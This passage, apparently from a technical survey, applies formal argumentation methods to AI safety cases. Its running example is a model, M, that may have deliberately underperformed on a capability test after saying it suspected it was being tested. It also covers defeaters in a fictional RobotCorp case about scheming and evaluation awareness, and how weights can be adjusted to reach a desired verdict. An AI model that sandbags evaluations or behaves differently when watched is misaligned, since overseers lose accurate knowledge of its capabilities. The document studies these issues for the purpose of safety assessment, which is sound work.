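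In Dung's framework, the argument about poverty defeats the argument about compensation, so the objection from Carla's property rights stands and Hal's justification fails. When the framework also accounts for how audiences rank values, every audience accepts Hal's justification. People who rank life first reject the property objection, while people who rank property first insist on compensation, which answers the objection. The two groups still disagree about whether Hal has to compensate Carla.

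### The dispute over M under six rankings

Suppose A1 promotes measured results, A2 promotes expert judgement, and B1 and D1 both promote caution. These three values can be ranked in six ways. In the table, an audience accepts S if it accepts A1 or A2, and rejects S if it accepts B1. The last column shows the verdict if D1's attack on A1 succeeds for every audience, a case discussed below.

| Ranking, highest value first | Arguments accepted | Verdict on S | Verdict if D1 always defeats A1 |
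|---|---|---|---|
| Measured results, caution, judgement | A1, A2, D1 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Measured results, judgement, caution | A1, A2, D1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Caution, measured results, judgement | B1, D1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Caution, judgement, measured results | B1, D1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Judgement, caution, measured results | A2, D1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Judgement, measured results, caution | A1, A2, D1 | Accepted | Accepted |

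An audience that ranks measured results first, caution second and judgement third accepts A1, because neither B1 nor D1 can defeat it. A1 also defeats B1, which would otherwise have defeated A2. If the audience ranks caution first, measured results second and judgement third, B1 and D1 defeat A1, B1 defeats A2, and S has no support left. If it ranks judgement first, caution second and measured results third, D1 defeats A1 but A2 defeats B1, so S rests on the survey alone.

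S is subjectively acceptable because four of the six audiences accept it. D1 is objectively acceptable because nothing attacks it. In the table, only audiences that rank caution first reject S. Deciding whether tests are better than expert opinion would therefore not change the verdict on S.

The developer can also try to persuade a reviewer who ranks caution first without asking them to change that ranking. Suppose some answers to the outside team's tasks had leaked, and the developer argues that a cautious tester discards contaminated results whatever they show. This argument promotes the same value as B1, so its attack on B1 succeeds for every audience. A2 then survives under all six rankings, and S becomes objectively acceptable.

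### Whether a dispute over evidence is about values

These results depend on the labels, which are questionable. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) describe values as goods desirable in themselves and warn against confusing them with the strength, certainty or probability of an argument. Measured results and expert judgement hardly fit that description, because they are kinds of evidence, and someone who prefers one to the other probably thinks it is more reliable.

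In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw a related distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the world, so questions of fact have right answers. When people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their desires, and they can reasonably disagree even if they know all the facts. Letting values decide what is true would be wishful thinking. Whether M can solve half the tasks is a question of fact, so a reviewer who says M has reached the threshold because caution matters more than measurement makes the same mistake, though with a pessimistic conclusion.

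Bench-Capon treats "fact" as a value that every audience must rank first. If Carla had plenty of insulin, that fact defeats the argument that Hal endangered her life, however highly the audience ranks life. D1 rests on a recorded fact, M's remarks about being tested. If D1 is labelled as a fact, the last column of the table applies. The audience that ranks measured results first, caution second and judgement third then rejects S, and the verdict depends only on whether judgement outranks caution.

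*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) gives a different reason for the same result. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutting attack, which targets the inference, should succeed whatever the audience prefers. If an object looks red but a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red. Similarly, valuing measurement highly does not make a test informative if M held back. If the developer produced an argument against D1, preferences could still help decide whether M held back.

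But the 30% and 55% scores are facts too. If A1, B1 and D1 are all labelled "fact" and A2 remains a matter of judgement, every audience rejects S, because D1 defeats A1 and B1 defeats A2. Whoever assigns the labels can therefore reduce the number of audiences that accept S from four to none without changing any argument or attack.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard choosing the values as part of formulating the problem. Some researchers have used general lists from psychology, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but lists made for a particular problem remain common. Arguments that promote several values are another difficulty. B1, for instance, is both a measured result and a reason for caution. *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the framework to allow such arguments, though somebody still has to choose the labels.

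A better response is to use the ranking of values only to decide what to do, not to assess the evidence. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a standard pattern for arguments about what to do: in these circumstances, take this action, to bring about new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value. Their example is whether the British government should install speed cameras. They first settle the factual questions, such as whether drivers would slow down and whether fewer people would then die, and only then rank the values.

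If both answers are yes, an audience that ranks the government's budget first, then life, then freedom, then compliance with the law installs the cameras. An audience that swaps life and freedom does nothing, because cameras intrude on privacy and educating drivers costs too much. If drivers would keep speeding, the first audience still installs the cameras, but for the sake of the budget.

The parties to the dispute over M could likewise first investigate whether M held back and whether the 55% score was sound, then argue about whether to release M, which might promote usefulness to customers, or delay it, which might promote public safety. If some facts remain unsettled, Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded assume whichever answers suit them, so an argument is persuasive only if it holds up under every possible answer. When a developer has to convince a reviewer, this rule in effect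 puts the burden of persuasion on the developer.

### Where the rankings come from

The purpose of the discussion determines whose ranking matters. In persuasion, according to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, the ranking of the person being persuaded matters, so the persuader may have to ask for it. In joint deliberation neither party can impose a ranking, and they need to find one both can accept. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies groups whose members each have their own ranking.

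Rankings can also come from past decisions. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have derived them from precedents such as *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case. Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court decided for Pierson because Post had never possessed the fox. In value-based terms, it ranked having a clear rule above encouraging a useful activity, hunting vermin. A company's earlier release decisions could serve as precedents for the dispute over M, although the company's priorities may have changed since.

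Bench-Capon and colleagues also show how to work backwards from the arguments a person accepts to a ranking that would explain them. Someone who accepts A2 and D1 but rejects A1 and B1 must rank judgement over caution over measured results. No complete ranking leads to accepting both A1 and B1. More than one ranking can fit the same choices. Three rankings lead to accepting A1, A2 and D1, and they share only the placing of measured results above caution.

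Researchers have tested value rankings against people's behaviour in experiments from behavioural economics. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that rankings chosen to represent cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life gave predictions very close to the results from 15 small-scale societies. Those results had been public for years by then, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

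People may not have ranked their values before a debate begins. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore describe a dialogue in which a participant names the arguments they want to keep and those they refuse to accept, and commits to a preference between values only when an opponent's attack forces them to. This is realistic, but it makes rationalisation easy, because a developer that wants to keep A1 needs only to declare that measured results outrank caution.

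The framework provides some protection, because a preference between two values applies to every argument that promotes them. If a later model scores badly on a test and the developer offers a cautious reason to distrust the score, the developer must disregard that reason under the same preference. This works only if someone records the rankings and holds the developer to them. The parties can also argue about the ranking itself. Sanjay Modgil extended Dung's theory so that an argument can attack an attack. With this extension, the graph can include a reason for ranking caution first.

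### Cost, structure and degree

The number of rankings grows quickly, from six for three values to about 3.6 million for ten. Evaluating the arguments for one complete ranking is fast, but Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete and whether it is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. In practice this is a minor obstacle, because many disputes involve only two or three values. If the developer and the reviewer state their rankings, only those two rankings need checking.

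A more serious problem is that the framework ignores how arguments are built. Suppose the developer extends A1 into a longer argument that M is below the threshold and can therefore be released without extra safeguards, and labels this argument with the value of usefulness. An audience that ranks usefulness first, caution second and measured results third would find that B1 defeats A1 but not the longer argument. It would accept releasing M because M is below the threshold, while rejecting the argument that M is below it. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives an abstract example of this error and avoids it by comparing the attacker only with the step it attacks. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, adds values to ASPIC+, a framework that represents the steps in an argument.

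A ranking also cannot express degree. For an audience that puts caution first, B1 defeats A1 whether the outside team tested 90% of the tasks or 5%. Replacing the developer's single test with ten independent ones would not change the result either, because the framework compares the values that arguments promote and ignores how much evidence supports each argument.

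## Weighted attacks and graded strength

A ranking of values can settle which argument defeats which, but it doesn't measure how strong either argument is. Two families of formal models add strength to the graph as numbers. Weighted argument systems assign a number to each attack and let an audience disregard attacks up to a limited total weight. Quantitative bipolar frameworks give each argument a starting strength, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower.

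### A budget for disregarding attacks

*Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) extends Dung's framework by giving every attack a positive weight, which indicates how reluctant an audience would be to disregard it. The weights are on attacks because a strong argument can make a weak attack. In the paper's example, a house is affordable, large enough and in a good location, but has subsidence that would be ruinously expensive to fix. The arguments for and against buying are both strong, but the subsidence is a far better objection to buying than the location is to walking away.

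The audience also has an inconsistency budget, β. It may delete any set of attacks whose weights add up to β or less, and then applies Dung's definitions to the remaining attacks. A budget of 0 gives Dung's original results.

Without the survey, the dispute over model M has three arguments: A1 (M's test score), B1 (the outside team's result) and D1 (M's suspicion of being tested). Suppose D1's attack on A1 has a weight of 2, B1's attack on A1 has a weight of 3, and A1's attack on B1 has a weight of 4. With a budget of 0, the grounded extension is {D1, B1}, which means that M has reached the threshold. A budget of 2 lets the audience disregard D1's attack. A1 and B1 then attack each other, so only D1 is certain and the verdict on M is open. A budget of 5 lets the audience disregard B1's attack on A1 as well and accept {D1, A1}. The budget thus permits an inconsistency, since the audience trusts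 the test score while also accepting an argument that the score is unreliable.

Dunne and colleagues prefer solutions that need a smaller budget. On that view, the 5 measures how much a developer asks a reviewer to overlook when it relies on the test score. A budget can also help where Dung's theory gives no answer. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes three arguments that attack each other in a circle. No conflict-free set of these arguments attacks every argument outside it, but a budget of 3 allows enough of the attacks to be ignored that such a set exists.

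Dunne and colleagues suggest setting the weights by counting the people who endorse an attack, measuring how badly two arguments contradict each other, or asking a decision-maker to rank the types of attack. They add that in a ranking only the relative sizes of the weights matter. That is hard to reconcile with the budget, which adds the weights up. Weights of 2, 3 and 4 give the same ranking as weights of 1, 2 and 4, but disregarding the two weaker attacks uses more of the budget than disregarding the strongest in the first case and less in the second.

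The budget also makes the computation harder. Dung's grounded extension is unique and quick to compute. With a budget there may be many grounded extensions, because each permitted set of deletions can produce its own. Dunne and colleagues proved that deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one of them is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it belongs to all of them is coNP-complete, even if the graph has no loops. Three attacks allow up to eight sets of deletions, few enough to check by hand, but 40 attacks allow up to about a trillion.

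### Base strengths and DF-QuAD

In a quantitative bipolar framework, every argument and disputed statement starts with a base strength between 0 and 1. An update rule combines this with the strengths of any supporters and attackers to give a final strength. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues explain in *Belief Function Propagation in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that a base strength can represent prior confidence, an initial bias or a summary of users' votes. They say that choosing a base strength is a major challenge when opinions are uncertain.

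One of the most popular update rules is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. For an argument or statement with base strength *b*, it works as follows:

1. Combine the final strengths of the supporters into *sup* = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…, with one factor for each supporter. If there are none, *sup* is 0.
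2. Combine the attackers into *att* in the same way.
3. If *sup* is larger, the final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*sup* − *att*). Otherwise it is *b* − *b*(*att* − *sup*).

The difference between *sup* and *att* is therefore the fraction of the remaining distance to 1, or to 0, that the strength moves.

For the dispute over M, let S (the claim that M is below the threshold) have a base strength of 0.5, and let the Carneades weights serve as the base strengths of the arguments. D1 attacks A1, A1 and A2 (the survey of specialists) support S, and B1 attacks S. With the developer's weights, D1 reduces A1 from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. This makes *sup* 1 − 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78, and *att* is 0.4, so the final strength of S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69. With the reviewer's weights, D1 reduces A1 from 0.6 to 0.24. This makes *sup* 1 − 0.76 × 0.7 = 0.468, and *att* is 0.5, so the final strength of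 S is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.032, or about 0.48.

DF-QuAD avoids the abrupt switch in Carneades, where raising the reviewer's weight for D1 from 0.5 to 0.51 removed A1 altogether. Under DF-QuAD, the same change lowers S from 0.505 to 0.503. A reviewer who half suspects that M held back can trust the score less instead of discarding it.

The drawback is that repeated evidence counts again. *sup* uses the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so it treats A1 and A2 as independent even if the specialists based their opinion on M's score. If the developer added ten copies of the survey, each with the reviewer's strength of 0.3, S would rise from 0.48 to 0.74. In Carneades, the copies would have no effect.

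### What the final number leaves open

A final strength of 0.69 does not settle whether to accept S. If the policy sets the cut-off at 0.45, both audiences accept S. If the cut-off is 0.5, only the developer does, and if it is 0.7, neither does. DF-QuAD gives no reason to prefer any of these cut-offs, so somebody has to choose how much proof is enough, as with the proof standards in Carneades.

The base strength of S is a second choice of this kind. A value of 0.5 favours neither party. If the policy is to presume a model unsafe, S might start at 0.2, and would then reach only 0.50 with the developer's weights and 0.19 with the reviewer's. If S started at 0.9, the reviewer's weights would give 0.87. The reviewer finds the arguments almost evenly balanced, so with those weights the final strength stays close to the base strength.

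A range would be more honest than a single number. The developer gives the supporting arguments more weight than the reviewer does, and the opposing ones less. If a board knows only that each weight lies between the two parties' figures, it can conclude that S lies between 0.48 and 0.69. Thieyre and colleagues developed a more refined version, in which a user spreads belief over several ranges for each base strength and calculates what follows for the final strengths. They show that a simpler method, which carries forward only the expected values, can produce overconfident results. Their method assumes that the uncertainties about different arguments are independent, which would be doubtful for A1 and A2.

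### Rival update rules

DF-QuAD replaced an older rule, QuAD, which gave weak attacks too much effect. Without B1, the developer's weights give S a strength of 0.89 under either rule. Adding an objection with a strength of only 0.01 lowers S to 0.69 under QuAD but hardly changes it under DF-QuAD.

Several newer rules add up the strengths of the supporters and subtract those of the attackers. They differ in how they convert the total into a change of strength. Quadratic energy squares it, which makes small totals count for little. The Euler-based rule uses an exponential, and the MLP-based rule uses the S-shaped curve common in neural networks. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, give formulas for all three, which produce these results for the dispute over M:

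| Rule | A1 after D1's attack (developer) | S (developer) | A1 after D1's attack (reviewer) | S (reviewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Euler-based | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MLP-based | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

With a cut-off of 0.5 and the same weights, the reviewer rejects S under DF-QuAD but accepts it under the other three rules. The main reason is D1, which reduces the strength of A1 by 60% under DF-QuAD but by only 26% under quadratic energy. With a cut-off of 0.7, the developer's case narrowly fails under DF-QuAD but passes under quadratic energy. Because the same cut-off means something different under each rule, a policy that specifies a cut-off also has to specify the rule.

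Alfano and colleagues show the divergence with a small graph without loops. A claim that AI's effect on employment remains uncertain has a base strength of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9, and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based rule. They also report 0.62 under the MLP-based rule, which would be an increase, but the formula they print gives 0.35. If 0.35 is used, all four rules lower the claim's strength, but by different amounts.

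### Properties for judging the rules

Researchers usually compare update rules by listing properties that a reasonable rule should have and checking which rules have them. Alfano and colleagues use twelve properties. The quadratic energy rule has all twelve, and DF-QuAD lacks five.

Whether a rule satisfies monotonicity, one of the five, depends on the definition. A rule is monotonic if a statement with more attackers, fewer supporters or a lower base strength never ends up stronger. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), which uses DF-QuAD and quadratic energy to look for possible agreement between people in conflict, lists both as monotonic but only quadratic energy as strictly monotonic. Under DF-QuAD's formula, another attacker can never strengthen a statement, but it has no effect if an existing attacker already has a strength of 1, so DF-QuAD fails the strict version.

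Open-mindedness requires that enough evidence can push any statement close to 0 or 1. DF-QuAD lacks this property because a single supporter with a strength of 1 prevents any number of attackers from pushing a statement below its base strength. If a developer persuaded the reviewer to give one supporting argument full strength, no number of objections could push S below its base strength of 0.5. The Euler-based rule also lacks this property because a statement can never fall below the square of its base strength, which is 0.25 for S.

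Some of the properties are questionable for safety cases. Duality requires a rule to treat attack and support symmetrically, but a policy that presumes a model unsafe might need to give objections more weight. A rule that satisfies every property can also behave in unwelcome ways. Suppose S has one unanswered objection with a strength of 0.9 and five supporters with a strength of 0.8 each. Quadratic energy raises S to 0.95, because the supporters outnumber the objection. DF-QuAD gives only 0.55, which is closer to the Carneades standard of beyond reasonable doubt, where one strong objection can block acceptance.

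Alfano and colleagues propose new rules that have all twelve properties and also take account of how evenly the arguments are divided. In their example, two attackers with a strength of 1 reduce a statement's strength from 1 to 0.2. Adding five attackers and five supporters of the same strength leaves it at 0.2 under quadratic energy, because the totals still differ by two, but one of the new rules raises it to 0.9. That may be sensible for a public debate, where seven against five is nearly a draw, but it is alarming for a safety claim, because the number of unanswered objections has risen from two to seven.

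In 2015 Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues argued that researchers should compare decision-support methods in context, with help from experts in the field, rather than search for a "universally best" one. The example of the seven objections supports this view. A list of abstract properties does not determine whether supporting arguments should be able to override a serious objection by number, because that is a question about safety.

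An argument's final strength can be undefined if the graph contains loops, because most rules calculate strength by repeated updating, which may never settle (*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, 2026). Under the new rules of Alfano and colleagues, strengths settled in at least 95% of their test graphs, but in one small example an argument's strength alternated between 1 and 0.5 indefinitely.

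### Arguments with several premises

These frameworks treat an argument as a single point, even if it depends on several premises. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, put the base strengths on the premises instead. In their example, a picnic is a bad idea if the forecast is bad and no friends are around. The picnic has a base strength of 1, the bad forecast 0.1 and the absence of friends 0.2. If each premise were a separate attacker, DF-QuAD would reduce the picnic's strength to 0.72. But the objection needs both premises, so their strengths are combined into a single attack. Multiplying them gives an attack of 0.02 and leaves the picnic at 0.98, while using the lower of the two gives an attack of 0.1 and leaves it at 0.90.

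The choice between multiplying and taking the minimum would matter for M. Suppose B1 needs two premises: that no answers had leaked, and that the outside team tested a representative part of the set. The reviewer gives each a strength of 0.7. Multiplying gives B1 a strength of 0.49, which leaves S at 0.49. Taking the minimum gives B1 a strength of 0.7, which reduces S to 0.38. In tests on artificial examples, Rapberger and colleagues found that final strengths converged in 90% of scenarios with their approach, compared with only about 70% when everything was first converted to an ordinary graph.

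They list engineering decisions, social media, online reviews and explaining AI systems among the applications of graded strength, but not safety cases. The nearest application is engineering decision support, for which Rago and colleagues designed DF-QuAD. Choosing between designs is easier than showing that one of them is safe enough, because the better design only has to score higher than its rivals, whereas a safety claim has to reach a fixed cut-off. These methods don't specify what that cut-off should be.

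### Choosing weights to suit a conclusion

The usual calculation goes from base strengths to a conclusion. In *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022) instead start with a graph, an update rule and a desired ranking of the arguments, then look for base strengths that produce that ranking.

Under one rule for computing strength, a suitable choice of base strengths can produce any ranking of the arguments, whatever the attacks. The rule sets an argument's final strength to its base strength divided by 1 plus the total final strength of its attackers. The base strength needed is therefore the chosen final strength multiplied by 1 plus the total final strength chosen for the attackers. For example, if D1 is the only attacker of A1 and nothing attacks D1, final strengths of 0.4 for A1 and 0.2 for D1 require base strengths of 0.48 and 0.2. A ranking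 fixes only the order of the final strengths, so they can always be made small enough to keep every base strength below 1.

Exact final strengths are harder to achieve. Under this rule, two arguments that attack each other cannot both end at 0.9, because each would need a base strength of 1.71, which is above the allowed maximum. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) investigates whether base strengths can always be found that produce specified final strengths.

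Oren and colleagues used a numerical search, which works for several rules. It sets a target for each argument, then repeatedly adjusts the base strength of whichever argument is furthest from its target. They tested it on graphs of 10 to 150 arguments, with randomly chosen desired rankings, under three rules that allow only attacks. It found suitable base strengths every time, though they could not prove that it always would. In a second paper, *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022), they and Assaf Libman replaced the search with an exact solution for a class of rules.

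Oren and colleagues left out DF-QuAD because its designers intended it for graphs without loops, but it can be applied to the dispute over M, which has no loops and is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the policy accepts S at 0.6, and the developer wants to know what would raise the reviewer's result from 0.48 to that level. Raising the strength of the survey from 0.3 to 0.61 would be enough, as would lowering B1 from 0.5 to 0.26, but either change would attract attention. Changing all four weights by only 0.1, raising A1 and A2 and lowering B1 and D1, also brings S to just over 0.6. The reviewer would struggle to tell this adjustment from an honest reassessment, because nobody can say that 0.7 is a wrong strength for A1 if 0.6 was right.

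The reviewer can use the same calculation to check how fragile a verdict is. With a cut-off of 0.5, lowering D1 from 0.6 to 0.52 reverses the rejection of S. Few people could defend a difference of 0.08 in how seriously to take M's remarks about being tested, so the reviewer should not base a rejection on that number. It would be better to find out whether M's performance changes when it suspects a test.

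## Objections recorded inside engineering safety cases

Safety engineers rarely assign numbers to objections. They usually attach each objection to the part of the safety case it challenges, investigate it, and then either answer it or change the case. If the developer and the reviewer of model M worked this way, they would argue about whether the developer had answered the outside team's result, not about whether that result should get a weight of 0.4 or 0.5.

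### Drawing a challenge in GSN

In GSN's dialectic extension, a challenge is a special arrow that can point to a box or another arrow. The reviewer could use B1 (the outside team's 55%) to challenge the goal that M is below the threshold. The suspicion that M held back would be a challenge to the arrow connecting M's 30% score to that goal, and evidence of grading mistakes would be a challenge to the circle that refers to the test results. If a challenge succeeds, the engineers mark the goal or arrow with a large X.

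GSN has no fixed rule for what an X does to the rest of the diagram. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the standard leaves this to expert judgement and that engineers are expected to rework the argument. Engineers can also choose how to present the challenges in the final version. Two teams could therefore treat B1 quite differently and both comply with the standard.

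### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to write assurance cases, which cover security and other properties as well as safety. They want a finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that they are confident no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change the verdict.

Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the case. It may begin as a vague doubt that something is wrong, which investigation turns into a specific claim with its own argument and evidence. Every claim in the case is true, false or unsupported, according to these rules:

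- A claim is true if all the claims beneath it are true, including any sideclaim (a stated condition under which the step is sound). Otherwise it is unsupported.
- An ordinary defeater makes its target unsupported unless the defeater is false. It has this effect even if nobody has investigated it yet.
- An exact defeater states the negation of its target. If the defeater is true, the target is false, and if the defeater is false, the target is true.
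- Evidence that strongly contradicts the claim it was meant to support makes that claim false.

Suppose the reviewer attaches "M held back" to A1, the argument from M's test score, without offering any evidence. S, the claim that M is below the threshold, becomes unsupported. In Carneades the reviewer would have to produce some evidence for this exception, but in Assurance 2.0 raising the doubt is enough, and the developer has to deal with every doubt that anyone records.

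A2, the survey of specialists, is not enough to establish S either. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that when a case contains two alternative arguments for a claim, both must succeed, because otherwise the developer could complete one and neglect the other. Adding the survey in Assurance 2.0 gives the developer another argument to defend, whereas adding a weak argument in Carneades does no harm, because only the strongest argument for S counts.

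### Defeaters of defeaters

The developer can answer a defeater with another defeater. For example, D1 is M's suspicion of being tested. Evidence that M's outputs express the same suspicion in everyday use, where M performs no worse, would undermine D1.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a successful second-level defeater as refuting the first, but under their rules only an exact defeater does so. An ordinary one just makes the first defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks S. Defeating D1 would restore A1 in Dung's theory, but under the Assurance 2.0 rules the developer must restore it with an exact defeater, which here means establishing that M did not hold back. The Assurance 2.0 software did not yet do this kind of reasoning when the 2024 report appeared.

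A developer can make such defeaters less likely by checking whether its evidence distinguishes the claim from its negation. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage. But the statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in the engines had tended not to return, so they were missing from the sample. He recommended armouring the places with the fewest holes.

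Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate a claim about what someone measured, such as "M solved 30% of the tasks", from a claim about what the measurement means, such as "M cannot solve half of them". Assessors can judge the step from the first claim to the second by asking how likely a score of 30% would be if M could solve half. If M was willing and able to hold back, that score would be quite likely, so it is weak evidence that M cannot solve half.

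### Arguing by elimination

In eliminative argumentation, the developer starts from the opposite claim, that M has reached the threshold, lists every way that could be true despite the test score, and tries to rule each one out. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein based the method on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists should establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Engineers have applied it to real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

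Its main attraction is that it asks engineers to look for failures, which addresses Nancy Leveson's complaint about one-sided evidence. Its weakness is that the list of possible failures may be incomplete. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed light that seems fine because the bulb, switch and wiring all work, but whose bulb might burn out next week.

For M, the list might include holding back, weak tools, grading mistakes and unrepresentative tasks. Refuting all four does not alone establish S, because M could still be over the threshold for a reason not on the list. The developer needs a separate argument that the list is complete, and the reviewer can challenge that argument too.

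### Whether the finished case should contain objections

Defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are supposed to be temporary. Before the case is finished, the developer must refute each defeater, change the case so that the defeater no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. Refuted defeaters can remain in the file as commentary, which the software can hide, but they no longer affect the argument.

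Bloomfield and Rushby allow two kinds of residual doubt. Some doubts, such as a program's warnings about coding style, are negligible even in large numbers. Others are minor individually but could add up, so the developer has to limit their number; ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not. The developer must eliminate or reduce any doubt that poses a significant risk on its own. The finished argument is therefore entirely positive, in line with their colleague Shankar's description of an assurance argument as "a brief, not a debate".

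Other methods keep the debate in the finished case. Cyra and Górski's method for assessing argument structures, for example, retains counterarguments and weighs them against supporting arguments. Takai and Kido drew on Carneades to extend GSN.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, argues against using formal argumentation to decide whether a safety case is good enough. He accepts that a robot with conflicting sensor readings or a doctor with conflicting test results needs a way to draw reasonable conclusions from inconsistent information. But he argues that people who write safety cases have a duty to resolve the conflict before anyone relies on the system. If two tests of a braking system give conflicting results, engineers should find out why rather than calculate which test is stronger. Rushby would allow such calculations only as a way to explore the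 consequences of an objection.

This is persuasive when the parties can resolve the conflict and can safely wait, but less so for M, because they may never find out whether M held back, and a safety board still has to decide what to do. The rules of Assurance 2.0 in effect favor refusing to release M, which is a sensible default when delay does little harm. That default helps little when delay is also dangerous, for instance if hospitals need M to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

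Assurance 2.0 also still requires weighing. To accept a residual doubt, the developer must show that the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below some threshold of concern. A developer who thinks M almost certainly did its best might call the remaining doubt minor, while a reviewer thinking of catastrophic misuse would call it significant. This would be much the same argument they had over the weight of D1, except that they are now choosing a label. If the software then hides the defeaters, a board member who reads only the final argument will not know that the parties disagreed.

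### Eighteen defeaters in one AI case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of four spent 12 weeks applying Assurance 2.0 to a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Part of the team's argument came from a real safety case in which Google DeepMind claimed that the model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue unintended goals.

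Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters. Eleven target the inherited inability argument, four concern the company's controls, and three concern the structure of the case. They rate six as high in severity, though one of these only for the inability argument. Only one of the 18 no longer applies, because the team withdrew the assumption it attacked. Several match points in the dispute over M:

| Defeater in the RobotCorp case | Severity | Counterpart in the dispute over M |
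|---|---|---|
| The model could recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour | High (for the inability argument) | M may have held back |
| Tools, memory and accumulated context might add abilities that the tested model lacked | High | An outside team with better tools reached 55% |
| Two supposedly separate claims rest on the same method of testing | High | The specialists may have relied on M's score |
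| "Basic situational awareness" is too vague to determine what would satisfy or defeat the claim | Moderate | "Fully elicited" can mean different things |

The team first asked whether to deploy the agent, but the inherited argument had defeaters that the team could not overcome. So the team narrowed the agent's use, redesigned the system, and asked instead whether to fund further work on safety controls. Barrett and colleagues therefore do not claim that the agent is safe, and they warn against treating an open defeater as proof that the case will fail.

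### Where 1 in 10,000 comes from

One of the open defeaters concerns the top-level claim that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The defeater is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed how confident anyone should be that the agent meets it.

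A derivation would have to explain why this level of risk is acceptable. If the risk were the same every quarter, 1 in 10,000 would amount to about 1 in 2,500 a year. One company might accept that, but if 10,000 companies ran similar agents with the same quarterly risk, about one company's agents would cause unacceptable harm every quarter. Experiments can help estimate the risk, but they cannot determine how much of it RobotCorp may impose on its customers' workers.

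The lack of a derivation also affects the claims further down. The team assigns half of the permitted risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and the remaining quarter (1 in 40,000) to scheming. But it allows the same 1 in 40,000 for scheming through the robots' software alone, which leaves nothing for a scheming agent directly harming the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet divided the allowance between these two routes.

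The safety case by Barrett and colleagues also lacks a confidence assessment, which they consider it too immature to support. This is a problem because doubt about the argument can raise the overall risk. If an assessor is 95% confident that the risk is 1 in 10,000 but thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000 (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01), six times the target.

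Testing alone could hardly provide the confidence needed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other information, a period of failure-free testing gives only about a 50% chance that the next period of equal length will also be failure-free. They conclude that showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about a billion hours of testing. By the same reasoning, RobotCorp would need around 10,000 failure-free three-month deployments. In practice, engineers need far less testing because they already have confidence in the design, but developers have much less insight into how a large AI model works.

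Barrett and colleagues rate this defeater as moderate. That rating seems too low for a case meant to justify deployment, since every other numerical target depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure. It is easier to defend for a decision about whether to fund more work.

### Finding and documenting objections

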